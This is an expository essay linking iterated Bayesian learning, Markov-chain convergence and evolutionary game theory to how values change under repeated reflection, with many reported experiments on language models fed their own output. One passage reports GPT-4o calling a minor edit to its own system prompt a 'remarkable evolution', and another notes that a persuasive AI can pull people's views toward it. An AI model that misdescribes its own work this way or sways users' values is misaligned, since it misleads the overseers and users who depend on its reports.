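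The theorem depends on how learners choose and on where their data come from. The next table gives the results of four changes to the example.

| Version of the example | Long-run share of A | Multiplier per generation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 0.53 |
| Three encounters instead of one | 80% | 0.87 |
| Learners adopt the more probable hypothesis | 50% | 0.80 |
| The same, but behavior is only 75% reliable | 100% | 0 |
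| Learners sample and also meet a stranger themselves; B is true | 43% | 0.56 |

In the third row, a learner who sees help adopts A, and one who sees a refusal adopts B, which then has a probability of 69%. The prior therefore has no influence, and misleading behavior causes a switch 10% of the time in either direction. In the fourth row, A still has a probability of 57% after a refusal, so every learner adopts A and the starting value has no effect after one generation.

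Griffiths and Kalish show that learners of this kind can also exaggerate a slight leaning. Suppose that half of all encounters reveal nothing, because people with either attitude would act the same way, and that the rest are 90% reliable. After an uninformative encounter, a learner adopts A by default. The long-run share of A is then about 92% for any prior between 50% and 90%, so a community that barely leaned toward trust would end up as trusting as one that leaned toward it heavily.

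In the last row, strangers in fact don't deserve trust, and each learner's own encounter points to the truth 90% of the time. The long-run share of B rises from 20% to 57%. It stays well below 100% because each learner starts again from the prior and passes on very little information. Learners who ignored their predecessors and used only the prior and their own encounter would hold B 63% of the time. Seeing a predecessor's behavior lowers the share slightly because that behavior already reflects the prior, which the learner then counts a second time.

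*Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (2025) simulates chains in which each learner receives a limited message from the one before and also samples from the world. Learning was faster when learners drew two samples instead of one.

It is clear what could supply outside evidence for factual beliefs, but less clear for values. Someone who thinks that living by a value, or considering a new case, gives evidence about whether the value is right will expect reflection to correct the prior. But if moral intuitions only express what a person is already disposed to care about, there is no outside evidence, and those dispositions alone determine the long-run distribution of a sampling chain.

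### Stubborn minorities

Real learners don't share one prior. *When extremists win*, by Navarro, Perfors and colleagues, simulates chains in which each person learns a grammatical rule from ten sentences, some of which follow the rule, and produces ten new sentences for the next person. Some learners leaned weakly toward the rule and expected 67% of sentences to follow it, while others leaned strongly against it and expected 9%. Chains made up of only one kind of learner settled at 67% and 9%, as the theorem predicts. Chains with equal numbers of both kinds settled at 27%, below the learners' average expectation of 38%.

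A prior of this kind acts like a stock of imaginary sentences, which gives a way to derive the 27%. The weakly biased learner behaves as if they had already seen three sentences, two of which followed the rule, and the strongly biased learner as if they had seen eleven, one of which did. If m is the long-run share of rule-following sentences, weakly biased learners produce an average share of (2 + 10m)/13 and strongly biased learners (1 + 10m)/21. Half of the learners are of each kind, so m must equal the average of the two expressions, which gives m = 0.27. Weakly biased learners therefore move from an expected share of 67% to 36%, and strongly biased learners from 9% to about 17.5%.

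Navarro and colleagues also simulated a population in which 95% had no leaning and 5% were almost certain that the rule held. The average expectation was 52%, but sentences followed the rule almost 80% of the time. When learners adopted the most probable hypothesis instead of sampling, nearly everyone followed the rule by the hundredth generation.

Giving each learner more data doesn't change the long-run distribution when everyone has the same prior, but in a mixed population it gives stubborn learners more influence. By the arithmetic above, the stubborn 5% would raise the long-run share to 61% if each learner saw ten sentences and to 78% if each saw a hundred. With plenty of data, open-minded learners mostly repeat what they hear, and only the stubborn ones keep shifting the chain in one direction.

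In simulations where every learner had a different prior, the average belief shifted substantially only when the most extreme views were also the most confident and lay mainly on one side, but the spread of beliefs always narrowed. A forecaster who saw people's values converge after long discussion could mistake this for agreement on the merits, when the less confident people had merely moved toward the more confident.

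### Chains of real people

A 2007 experiment tested whether chains of people behave like chains of Bayesian learners. The experimenters arranged 288 psychology students in 32 chains of nine. Each student saw a horizontal bar and predicted the height of a vertical one, with corrections on 50 training trials and then without corrections on 50 more. Those last 50 predictions became the next student's training material, though the students didn't know this. The first student in each chain learned one of four patterns, in which height rose with width, fell with width, followed a U-shape or had no relation to width.

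Earlier experiments had shown that people tend to guess a rising straight line and learn it most easily, so the experimenters knew the likely prior in advance. The students settled on that line in 28 of the 32 chains, including 20 of the 24 that hadn't started with it. Three chains settled on a falling line and one didn't settle. According to *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), the change took between one and four generations. The paper also cites simulations in which learners who don't use Bayes' rule behave similarly.

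Nine generations are too few to measure a stationary distribution. A chain still producing a falling line at the end might have switched later, so the long-run share of falling lines could be anywhere from near zero to a sizeable minority.

*Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* describes other experiments, by Reali and Griffiths and by Smith and Wonnacott, in which the first person in each chain learned a small artificial language that varied unpredictably. Each adult learner showed only a weak bias against the variation, yet the chains gradually eliminated it. These small steps fit two explanations. People may exaggerate weak leanings, as learners who choose the most probable hypothesis do, or they may be samplers with a strong prior who saw enough data to change the language only a little at each step, as in the version with three encounters.

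Before the 2016 Australian election, Navarro and colleagues tested mixed populations by asking 196 American online workers and 124 Australian students who would be prime minister afterwards. The options were Malcolm Turnbull and Bill Shorten, who led the two main parties, and two retired prime ministers, John Howard of Australia and Gordon Brown of Britain. Each participant read a random suggestion from an imaginary friend who followed Australian politics closely but had been drinking.

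Another 80 people gave probabilities without a suggestion. The Americans among them gave each name between 21% and 29%, while the Australians gave Turnbull 47% and Shorten 35%. Among the participants who received a suggestion, 60% of the Americans followed it. The Australians chose Turnbull 58% of the time, mostly regardless of what the friend had said.

The researchers then built chains by computer, using each participant's answer as the suggestion for the next. In all-American chains, Brown received 42% of the answers and Turnbull 30%. When only 10% to 20% of the participants were Australian, Turnbull became the most common answer.

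In this case the stubborn people also knew more, so the Americans were sensible to defer to them. The simulations don't link confidence to knowledge, so the experiment shows how strong the effect is but not that it usually helps.

The all-American result also fits poorly with the original theorem, which predicts that those chains would match the Americans' prior, and that prior gave Brown only 23%. The Americans may have differed among themselves or chosen the likeliest name instead of sampling, and the groups were small enough for chance to matter.

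### One person's notes

Psychologists already use one-person chains. *Using category structures to test iterated learning*, by Griffiths, Christian and Kalish, describes a method in which a participant's answers generate what "either they or another participant" sees next. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) applies the same approach to language models.

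A woman might write a short summary of her values every year and forget the arguments behind them. The next year she works out her values again from only the summary and her dispositions. If the theorem applies to her, the experiences that led to her first set of values eventually have no effect, and the long-run probabilities of her holding each set of values are those her dispositions gave before she had considered anything. An AI that extrapolated her values this way would learn only what it could have learned by measuring her dispositions at the beginning.

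This happens only if she samples her conclusions, but someone trying to reflect well would more likely adopt whatever seemed best supported. Griffiths and Kalish cite evidence that people often match their choices to probabilities, though much of it comes from simple laboratory tasks. She must also throw away the original arguments. If she keeps them and adds new ones, the early reasons can go on influencing her.

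Her dispositions must also stay the same. This is the least plausible condition, because people who hope that reflection will improve them usually want it to change what they find convincing. If it did change her dispositions, they would belong in her value state, and the theorem does not determine where they would end up.

She must also interpret her notes correctly, and Navarro and colleagues show how easily that can go wrong. In their example, jurors who have all seen the same trial each think the evidence favors the plaintiff with probability 60%. They vote in turn, and each can make out the previous juror's vote from the marks on the notepad. If they treat that vote as separate evidence with 90% reliability, they count the same trial twice, and the long-run share of votes for the plaintiff is 67%.

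The diarist could make the same mistake. Suppose she has the prior from the example about strangers, her summary always records last year's conclusion exactly, and she treats it as an independent opinion that is right 90% of the time. She moves from A to B with probability 0.027 and from B to A with probability 0.308, so she holds A about 92% of the time in the long run instead of 80%. Repeated reflection would make her look more settled on A than her prior implies, although she had learned nothing.

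The evidence on whether one person behaves like a chain of different people is mixed. In *Homogeneity of Memory Errors in Abstract Visual Pattern Recall*, people tried to reproduce visual patterns, and one person's errors resembled each other more than they resembled other people's. The same paper cites an iterated learning study that found largely the same biases in chains within one person and chains across people. If individuals have distinct biases, each person's chain has its own stationary distribution, even when the person's starting opinion has no lasting effect.

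The paper also distinguishes ideas that survive because they are easy to remember from ideas that survive because people guess them when their memory fails. The diarist's values could last for either reason.

### Learners whose models are all wrong

A learner who keeps every observation ordinarily becomes more and more certain, and the belief stops moving. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) shows that this can fail when every hypothesis under consideration is wrong and the learner's actions determine what evidence comes in.

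Dai and colleagues study a learner with two models of the world. At each step it picks one at random, weighted by the models' current probabilities, takes the best action under that model, observes the result and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. This method is called Thompson sampling. They note that the learner's current belief is the state of a Markov process.

One of their applications is a firm that sets prices without knowing how demand responds to them. In a version with invented numbers, the firm assumes that it loses one sale for each dollar it adds to the price, but it really loses two. It is unsure only about the overall level of demand.

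| | Sales the optimistic model predicts | Sales the pessimistic model predicts | Real average sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of 6 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Price of 4 | 8 | 4 | 7 |

The optimistic model recommends a price of 6, where real sales are closer to the pessimistic prediction. The pessimistic model recommends a price of 4, where real sales are closer to the optimistic prediction. So whenever the firm favors one model, it sets that model's price and collects evidence for the other. Dai and colleagues prove that in this *self-defeating* case the belief never settles, and that its probability distribution approaches the same stationary distribution whatever the firm first believed, as long as it didn't rule out either model.

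The long-run weights depend on the relative strength of the evidence against each model, and they reflect neither the prior nor the truth. At a price of 6 the evidence counts against the optimistic model, and at a price of 4 it counts against the pessimistic one. In a stationary state these two pushes must average to zero. They are equally strong here, so the firm charges each price half of the time. If the push at 6 were three times as strong as the push at 4, the firm would charge 6 only a quarter of the time. The price of 4 earns 28 on average and the price of 6 earns 18, so the firm in the table forever earns an average of 5 less per period than it would by always charging 4.

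If the firm overestimates how much buyers care about price, each recommended price can instead produce evidence for the model that recommended it. In this *self-confirming* case, the firm eventually keeps one price for good, possibly the worse one. Which price it keeps depends on its initial belief and early luck, so the result is an endpoint distribution. In a third case, one model fits better at both prices, and the firm always comes to believe it. The same happens if one of the two models is exactly right, since no rival can fit better on average at any price.

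Dai and colleagues don't apply their results to values, but a similar pattern could arise in someone torn between two ways of living, each of which looks worse once they have tried it. Such a person could keep changing their mind while remembering everything, and the time they spent on each way of living would depend on how quickly they became disappointed with it. The pattern probably becomes less common when there are more ways of living to choose from. Dai and colleagues find that, if the models' errors are roughly symmetric, the conditions for lasting fluctuation among all the models become stricter as their number grows. The learner then tends to discard models until one is left, or fluctuates among the few that remain.

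## Language models that respond to their own output

A person goes through reflection only once, but experimenters can feed a language model (a program that has learned to continue text) its own output thousands of times and restart it from any text. This lets them observe whether the starting point still matters after many steps. Most of these experiments track wording and style, and only a few track moral views.

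### When the model sees only its last text

*Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that repeatedly process their own output. A model receives a sentence and an instruction, such as to rephrase it. Its answer becomes the next input, with the same instruction and settings and no memory of earlier steps. Each new text depends only on the one before it, so the texts form a Markov process.

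A model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, after giving every possible next token a probability. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) describes this smaller process as a finite-state Markov chain too. With *greedy decoding*, the model always takes the most probable token, so each text has exactly one successor. Because models limit the length of their answers, the number of possible texts is finite, though enormous. The sequence must therefore eventually repeat a text, and from then on it cycles through the same texts. A fixed point is a cycle of length one. Different starting texts can lead to different cycles, so the starting text can have a permanent effect.

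With *sampling*, the model draws each token at random. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities. Suppose the model gives "begin" 80% and "start" 20%, or odds of 4 to 1. At temperature 1 it draws with those odds. Temperature 0.6 raises the odds to the power 1/0.6, which makes them about 10 to 1, or 91% and 9%. As long as every token keeps some chance, the model can get from any text to any other within the length limit in a single step. The process is then irreducible and aperiodic, so it has a unique stationary distribution and approaches it from any starting text.

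This guarantee may have no practical value. If moving from one group of similar texts to another takes 25 successive tokens that each have a 1% chance, the move has a probability of 10^−50 at each step, and nobody could run a chain long enough to see it happen.

Many experimenters also use a cutoff called top-p, which can remove the guarantee altogether. With a top-p of 0.9, the model chooses only from the most probable tokens, taking just enough of them to reach a combined probability of 90%. In the example at temperature 0.6, "begin" alone has a probability above 90%, so "start" becomes impossible. Some texts may then be unreachable, and the process may have several closed classes. Geng and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees a single closed class or aperiodicity in their setting.

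In a conversation, the model reads all the earlier messages, not just the last one, so the messages alone are not a Markov process. The whole transcript is a Markov process, but it grows with every message and never returns to an earlier state, so it has no stationary distribution. This changes only when the transcript becomes too long for the model to read at once and the software starts to drop or summarize the oldest part.

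### Paraphrases that go in circles

In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025), Wang, Li and colleagues had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences, feeding each paraphrase back as the next input for 15 rounds. In each round the model produced ten candidates and kept the most probable one, which left little randomness in the process.

The models settled into alternating between two forms of each sentence. In one example, a US Senate rule is a "safeguard" against "dominating" the minority in one version and a "protection" against "overpowering" it in the next, and then the first wording returns. Wang and colleagues score this pattern by comparing each version with the one two rounds earlier, so a perfect two-step cycle scores 1. Llama3-70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86.

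They attribute the cycles partly to the fact that if B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B, and a model that once assigned A a high probability tends to do so again. Translating a text back and forth and polishing it produced similar cycles. When the model also received the previous version and had to write a text different from both, it fell into a cycle of three. A chain in a strict two-step cycle behaves like the person in the earlier example who finds each side persuasive in turn.

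Small disturbances didn't break the cycles. After each round, Wang and colleagues altered 5% of the text. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, and swapping words lowered it to 0.62. The cycle also survived when they switched at random among four instructions or alternated among four models. Picking a candidate at random instead of the most probable one weakened the cycle more.

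Geng and colleagues compared greedy decoding with sampling over 50 steps, starting from the first sentences of 450 documents. Greedy chains soon entered short cycles, which differed between models. From the same starting sentence, Qwen2.5-7B alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue", while Llama-3.1-8B alternated between two sentences about a story or narrative. Sampled chains kept producing new sentences for much longer. The next table shows the results of extending GPT-4o-mini's sampled chains to 500 steps.

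| Source of the starting sentence | Film scripts | Books | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of different sentences in 50 steps | 24 | 24 | 31 |
| Average number of different sentences in 500 steps | 104 | 106 | 163 |
| Chains with at most three different sentences in the last 50 steps | 7% | 11% | 5% |
| Chains still producing new sentences in the last 50 steps | 67% | 66% | 76% |

Geng and colleagues then tried to estimate the stationary distributions. For each chain, they listed the sentences it visited at least five times (usually about ten sentences) and treated all others as one extra state. They fitted a transition table to the first 250 steps and tested it on the last 250. The table predicted moderately well how long the chain would take to return to a sentence. But its stationary distribution predicted the second half less accurately than simply assuming that each sentence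 would keep its share from the first half. They conclude that the chains had not settled into a stationary regime.

The fitted tables imply the opposite. Their second eigenvalues were between about 0.6 and 0.7, which gives relaxation times of two or three steps, so the state of a chain that followed its table would barely depend on its start long before step 250. The slow movement must come from something the tables leave out. The most likely source is the extra state, which groups all the rare sentences together even though they may have different transition probabilities.

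The instruction also works against forgetting. A good paraphrase preserves the original's meaning, so a chain that starts from a sentence about a murder and one that starts from a sentence about a budget should stay on different subjects as long as the model paraphrases accurately.

### How much of the start survives

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, measured this loss of the starting point directly. They gave six models 20 human-written texts with an instruction to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it, or continue it. For each combination of model, text and instruction, they ran five chains of 50 steps. At each step, a fresh copy of the model received only the instruction and the previous text. They tracked toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, reading difficulty and length.

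For each property, they fitted a straight line that predicts a text's final value from its initial value. A slope of 1 means that differences between starting texts survive in full, and a slope of 0 means that they vanish. Suppose the line for positivity, which runs from −1 to 1, is

final = 0.4 + 0.2 × initial.

The most negative text then ends at 0.2 and the most positive at 0.6, so the gap between them shrinks from 2 to 0.4. Applying the line repeatedly moves every text toward 0.4/(1 − 0.2) = 0.5. Perez and colleagues call 0.5 the position of the attractor and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 its strength.

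By this measure, every combination of model, instruction and property had an attractor. Its strength depended heavily on the instruction. "Continue" produced the strongest attractors and "rephrase" the weakest. Toxicity had the strongest attractors of any property and quickly fell to near zero. Under "rephrase", the distribution of the texts' positivity stayed much as it began. So the starting text's influence fades faster when the model has more freedom, and much faster for some properties than for others.

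The positions of the attractors also varied with the model. GPT-3.5 tended to shorten texts over the chain, while GPT-4o-mini tended to lengthen them. In two models, the attractors for toxicity became stronger after fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, and those for length and difficulty moved. In these chains, the long-run result depends on the dispositions the model acquired in training, much as a chain of learners drifts toward the learners' prior.

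A straight-line fit can mislead if a process has more than one attractor. For the two Llama3 models, the final distribution of positivity had two separate peaks. Suppose that starting values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that texts starting below 0.5 all end at 0.2 while texts starting above 0.5 all end at 0.8. The fitted line then has a slope of 0.9 and points to a single weak attractor at 0.5, where no text ends. In this example the starting value permanently determines the outcome, although the slope alone would suggest that its influence eventually disappears.

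### Starting points that do meet

*Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* gives the best evidence that a language model's starting point can stop affecting its later outputs. In one experiment, GPT-4 saw the results of ten coin flips and estimated how many heads 100 more flips of the same coin would give. A program then generated ten new flips from that estimate for the next step. The experiment ran 100 chains of 12 steps, with starting chances of heads of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The estimated chance of heads moved toward 0 or 1, as it does in chains run with people. In another experiment, on the strengths of two causes, chains from four different starting points settled by the seventh or eighth step, according to a statistical test.

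The start fades quickly in the first experiment because ten coin flips are a weak record of the last estimate.

The result can be read as GPT-4's prior only if the theorem on chains of learners applies, and the theorem assumes that the model samples its answers in proportion to their posterior probabilities. For this reason, *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) separates stochastic from deterministic decision patterns in language models. If a model always gives its best answer, the long-run shares can be far from the prior, as in the example about trusting strangers.

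The researchers also used the method on questions without a known answer, such as when superhuman AI will arrive, for which GPT-4's median was 2042. This figure summarizes expectations GPT-4 picked up in training. Running the chain longer would give a better estimate of those expectations, but it wouldn't improve them.

### Models in conversation with themselves

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in 2025 that two copies of Claude Opus 4 left to talk to each other repeatedly reached what it called a "spiritual bliss" state. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) says this happened in more than 90% of such conversations. The copies first discussed philosophy, then thanked each other, and finally exchanged little more than symbols. Ko and Geiping pass on the possible explanation that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the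 other's positive tone. If every reply made the tone 10% stronger, it would be about 17 times as strong after 30 replies.

In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) tested whether other models behave the same way. For each of seven models, they ran five 60-message conversations between two copies of the model, with an open-ended prompt and "Hello!" as the first message. Another model sorted the stages of each conversation into six phases, the last two of which counted as spiritual bliss. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached these phases in the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly remained in earlier phases.

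The division between the two groups isn't absolute. Excluding Haiku, which declined to answer the researchers' questionnaires, 21 of the six remaining models' 30 conversations ended in bliss. The four models that usually reach bliss account for only 20 of the 30, so at least one conversation of Grok 4.3 or GPT-4.1 nano also ended in bliss.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues also gave the models a questionnaire about their outlook, with and without a finished conversation in context. After a conversation, the models were more likely to endorse moral relativism, relativism about truth, and the idea that nature is conscious. The opening prompt alone changed fewer answers. Endorsement of moral relativism rose whether or not the conversation had reached bliss. The evidence is thin, because the researchers gave the questionnaire after only one conversation per model.

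Ko and Geiping had two copies of each model debate a controversial proposal for 20 turns, one in favor and one against. They represented each answer's content and style as a list of 384 numbers and compared the final answers across 20 topics. Conversations from all the models began in a shared region, but each model's conversations moved to a region of their own. The researchers measured how distinct these regions were by dividing the average squared distance to the nearest other model's answers by the spread of the model's own answers. This ratio was above 1 for every model, from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. The regions also appeared when both copies had neutral roles, and selected debates returned to similar regions in three repeated runs.

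Ko and Geiping subtracted the average answer on each topic before making these comparisons. This is sensible for finding a model's habits, but it also removes most of the effect of where a conversation began. A debate about one topic presumably still ends as a debate about that topic. The recurring feature is a manner of arguing, such as Claude Haiku's comments on the discussion itself.

Different models influenced each other unequally when paired. Claude Haiku drew others toward its own style, while GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to influence. A model's region therefore depends on both the model and its partner, and a person who reflects with a persuasive AI might also end up somewhere they wouldn't have reached alone.

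### Models that rewrite their own principles

In most of these experiments the models weren't trying to improve anything. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) comes closer to reflection on values. It let six models rewrite their own system prompt, the instructions a model reads before a conversation. Each run began with an empty prompt. The model drafted a new version, tried it out in test conversations, and then either adopted a draft or declared no further change worthwhile, which ended the run. With each new version, it left its successor a message explaining the change. A third of the runs had no assigned goal, a third asked the model to make itself happier, and a third asked it to make itself better in whatever sense it chose. Runs normally stopped after 20 versions.

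| Model | Runs that ended by the model's choice | Average number of versions | Drafts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 2.8 | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 3.0 | 68% |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 12.6 | 18% |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 13.7 | 16% |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 17.7 | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 18.0 | 4% |

Whether a run ended depended more on the model than on the goal. Claude Opus 4.5 adopted 25 versions and stopped nine times, or at about one decision in four. GPT-4o adopted 243 versions and stopped once. Stroganov extended one of GPT-4o's runs to 101 versions, and it still didn't stop. The prompts in that run stayed at 200 to 300 words, but typically about 30% of the distinct words in each version were new. Version 50 kept all eight sections of version 49 and mostly replaced adjectives, but GPT-4o described the change in its note as a remarkable evolution.

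A declared stop is an absorbing state only because the experiment ends there. If someone restarted the model from the same prompt, it might well make another change. Stroganov found that honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred in the prompts of all six models and persisted through more than 100 revisions, while the wording around them kept changing. GPT-4o never stopped revising, so its process had not settled if the state is the exact text of the prompt, but the values mentioned in the prompt had hardly changed. Stroganov cautions that he measured the content of the prompts and not the models' behavior.

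The recurring values could come from the revision process or from the training that made each model an assistant. The experiment can't separate the two, since all 54 runs began with the same empty prompt. A clearer test would start some runs from a prompt that ranks loyalty above honesty and others from one with the reverse ranking, and check whether the final prompts still differed.

Two other experiments concern moral judgments directly. In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) repeatedly instructed models to correct the moral faults in their answers. Performance leveled off over successive rounds. They attribute this to the instructions activating moral concepts that then stabilize, but a score can level off while the answers still differ. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) reports that groups of identical models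 moved toward utilitarian judgments, which favor the best overall result, when they discussed moral dilemmas together. The reasons varied by model and mostly differed from those that move human groups. The experiment shows how judgments shifted during a discussion, but not where many rounds of discussion would lead.

For extrapolation, the most important question is whether the same model, started with different values, ends with the same ones after many revisions. Few experiments have tested this. Experiments that vary the starting point mostly study the tone of a text or estimates of quantities, and whether their runs end in the same place depends on how much each step passes on to the next.

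### Recurring states and long-run weights

A state that most runs reach within 60 messages can have a low weight in a stationary distribution. Suppose each conversation outside the bliss state has a 5% chance of entering it at each message. If conversations can never leave bliss, 95% of them are there after 60 messages. If they have a 0.1% chance of leaving at each message, 94% are there. An experiment with a few dozen conversations could not distinguish these two cases. But if the rare exits led to a third state that the models never left, such as repeating one symbol forever, the long-run weight of bliss would be zero.

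The conversations that Lopez-Sola and colleagues ran put only a loose limit on the chance of leaving the bliss phases. They ran five conversations with each of four models, and each conversation spent at least 30 messages in those phases, which gives about 600 messages without a lasting exit. If the chance of leaving were 0.5% per message, this would happen only about 5% of the time. The average stay is therefore probably longer than 200 messages, but the data set no upper limit on it.

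The growing transcript makes it harder to extrapolate further. As it fills with gratitude and symbols, the model's chance of leaving this pattern may fall with every message. If the chance falls fast enough, the conversation may never leave the pattern, as in a chain of learners who receive more and more data.

Long periods without change can also look like fixed points. In a preliminary experiment, *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (2024) passed a story along a chain of 50 copies of a model. The story stayed exactly the same for stretches and then changed in bursts.

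To find out whether a stationary distribution exists and what it is, an experimenter would first have to keep the process constant, for example by letting the model read only the last ten messages. They could then start many runs from very different texts, some already in the bliss state, and compare the distributions of outcomes at the same later step. They would need to compare whole distributions because two groups can have the same average but peak at different outcomes. If the starting text no longer matters, runs from different starts should differ no more than repeated runs from the same start. If a gap remains, the experimenter should check whether it is still shrinking.

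Long runs should also leave and reenter each common state several times, and a transition table fitted to the first half of a run should predict the share of time spent in each state during the second half. The chains of Geng and colleagues failed this second test.

When exits are too rare to see in a single run, many short runs can replace one long one. The experimenter would start runs in each state, count how often they leave and where they go, and then balance the flows as in the three-state example. If the chance of leaving the bliss state is 0.1% per message, 10,000 messages in that state would contain about ten exits, enough for a rough estimate. This method gives the right weights only if the states include everything that affects the next step. A phase label such as "spiritual" probably doesn't, because two conversations in the same phase can have different chances of leaving it.

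## Conventions and AI constitutions under constant noise

Exits from the bliss state were too rare to count. Economists who study social conventions have the same difficulty, because a population may keep one convention for longer than anyone can observe it. They calculate the long-run weights from the number of mistakes it would take to end each convention.

The idea goes back to Foster and Young (1990), whose *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* defined a kind of stability for systems that chance keeps disturbing and showed that it differs from being an attractor. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) and *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) applied it to populations whose members usually choose sensibly but sometimes make mistakes. These papers are about play in games. Extending them to reflection means treating a convention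 as a value state that a group shares, and a mistake as noise in how its members revise their values.

### Nine people and two conventions

*Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (Bergin and Lipman, 1996) uses a game in which each person chooses one of two actions, here called ambitious and cautious. The table shows what a person earns from each partner.

| Own action | Partner is ambitious | Partner is cautious |
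|---|---|---|
| Ambitious | 8 | 0 |
| Cautious | 4 | 6 |

Each period, each person plays with everyone else and picks the action that would have earned more against the others' latest choices. Caution earns more when over 40% of the others are cautious. Both conventions therefore sustain themselves, although everyone earns more when the whole group is ambitious.

Suppose the group has nine members. If three or fewer are cautious, everyone is ambitious in the next period. If four or more are cautious, everyone becomes cautious within two periods. As long as nobody makes a mistake, both conventions are absorbing states, and the starting choices determine which one the group reaches.

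In each period, each person now has a small chance of mistakenly doing the opposite of what they would otherwise have done. Ending the ambitious convention takes four mistakes in the same period, while ending the cautious one generally takes six, since that leaves only three cautious people. Mistakes in different periods rarely add up, because people correct them at the next step.

Bergin and Lipman describe the group as a Markov process. Any combination of mistakes is possible, so the process is ergodic. If the error rate is 1%, the chance that four particular people all make a mistake in one period is 0.01^4, or one in 100 million. For six particular people it is 0.01^6, or one in a trillion. In the long run the flows between the conventions must balance, so the odds in favor of caution are on the order of 10,000 to 1.

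A convention is *stochastically stable* if its long-run weight does not shrink toward zero as the error rate does. Here only caution meets this condition, because halving the error rate roughly quadruples the odds in its favor. Several states can be stochastically stable at once. In the three-state example, loyalty and impartiality both are, because shrinking both exit chances in proportion leaves their weights almost unchanged.

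The group spends nearly all its time in the convention that gives everyone a lower payoff. Caution is the *risk-dominant* action, meaning that it has the higher average payoff against a partner who is equally likely to choose either action (5, compared with 4 for ambition). According to the review *Evolutionary games on graphs*, only the risk-dominant convention is stochastically stable in simple games of this type. So a group's stochastically stable outlook may be one that all its members would prefer to exchange for another.

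### Sharp predictions arrive late

An ambitious group becomes cautious only after four simultaneous mistakes. The rough figures in the next table use only the number of mistakes required. The exact figures also account for the 126 possible groups of four, out of nine people, who could make those mistakes, and for less direct ways of leaving each convention.

| Error rate | Long-run odds for caution, rough | Exact | Average wait in periods, rough | Exact |
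|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 to 1 | 62 to 1 | 10,000 | 130 |
| 1% | 10,000 to 1 | 13,000 to 1 | 100 million | 830,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 million to 1 | 1.5 million to 1 | 1 trillion | 8 billion |

In the rough figures, the wait is the square of the odds, so if the predicted odds are ten times higher, the wait is a hundred times longer. If a period is one day, an ambitious group with a 1% error rate takes over 2,000 years on average to become cautious. Until then, the group's starting point determines its behavior.

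Larger groups take far longer. In a group of 100, at least 40 people must make a mistake at once, and at an error rate of 1% the average wait exceeds 10^52 periods. A designer who computed the stochastically stable values of such a group would know almost for certain which values it would hold in the long run, but the group will never reach that long run.

Ellison (2000), in *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability, and the Speed of Step-by-Step Evolution*, shows that populations change more quickly when they can take small steps between intermediate resting places. Suppose a group could pause at a halfway convention, and each move between neighboring conventions took mistakes by two particular people instead of four. With an error rate of 1%, each possible move has a one in 10,000 chance per period. From the halfway point the group is as likely to go back as forward, so the whole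 change takes 30,000 periods on average, compared with 100 million for the single jump. A moral change that people can adopt in parts, each tolerable in itself, may therefore happen within a few generations, while the same change made all at once would practically never happen.

Predictions from the low-noise limit can also be wrong at the actual noise level. *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* describes games with three strategies in which a stochastically stable strategy may appear arbitrarily rarely in the long run. One way this could happen is if the stable state has many alternatives. Suppose the stable state has weight 1 and a thousand alternatives each have a weight equal to the error rate. At an error rate of 1%, the alternatives have a combined weight of 10, so the group spends only about 9% of its time in the stable state. That share approaches 100% only when the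 error rate is far below one in a thousand.

*Epsilon-stability and the speed of learning in network games* (Azomahou and Opolot, 2014) generalizes stochastic stability to cases where mistakes are not vanishingly rare. An outcome is epsilon-stable if it has the most long-run weight under a given model of mistakes. To apply this to reflection, someone would need to know the actual error rate, not just that it was small.

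### Mistakes that depend on the state

So far, everyone has made mistakes at the same rate whatever the group was doing. Bergin and Lipman doubt this is reasonable. If mistakes are experiments, people should experiment less when they are earning the maximum. Members of an ambitious group earn the maximum, 8, whereas members of a cautious group earn 6 and might try something else in the hope of earning 8. If mistakes are errors of calculation, they should be more common in complicated situations.

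Suppose the error rate in the group of nine is ε when at least four people are cautious and ε^*a* when fewer are. The chance of ending the ambitious convention is then of order ε^(4*a*), while that of ending the cautious one is still of order ε^6. These orders are equal when *a* is 1.5. If *a* is larger, ambition becomes the stochastically stable convention.

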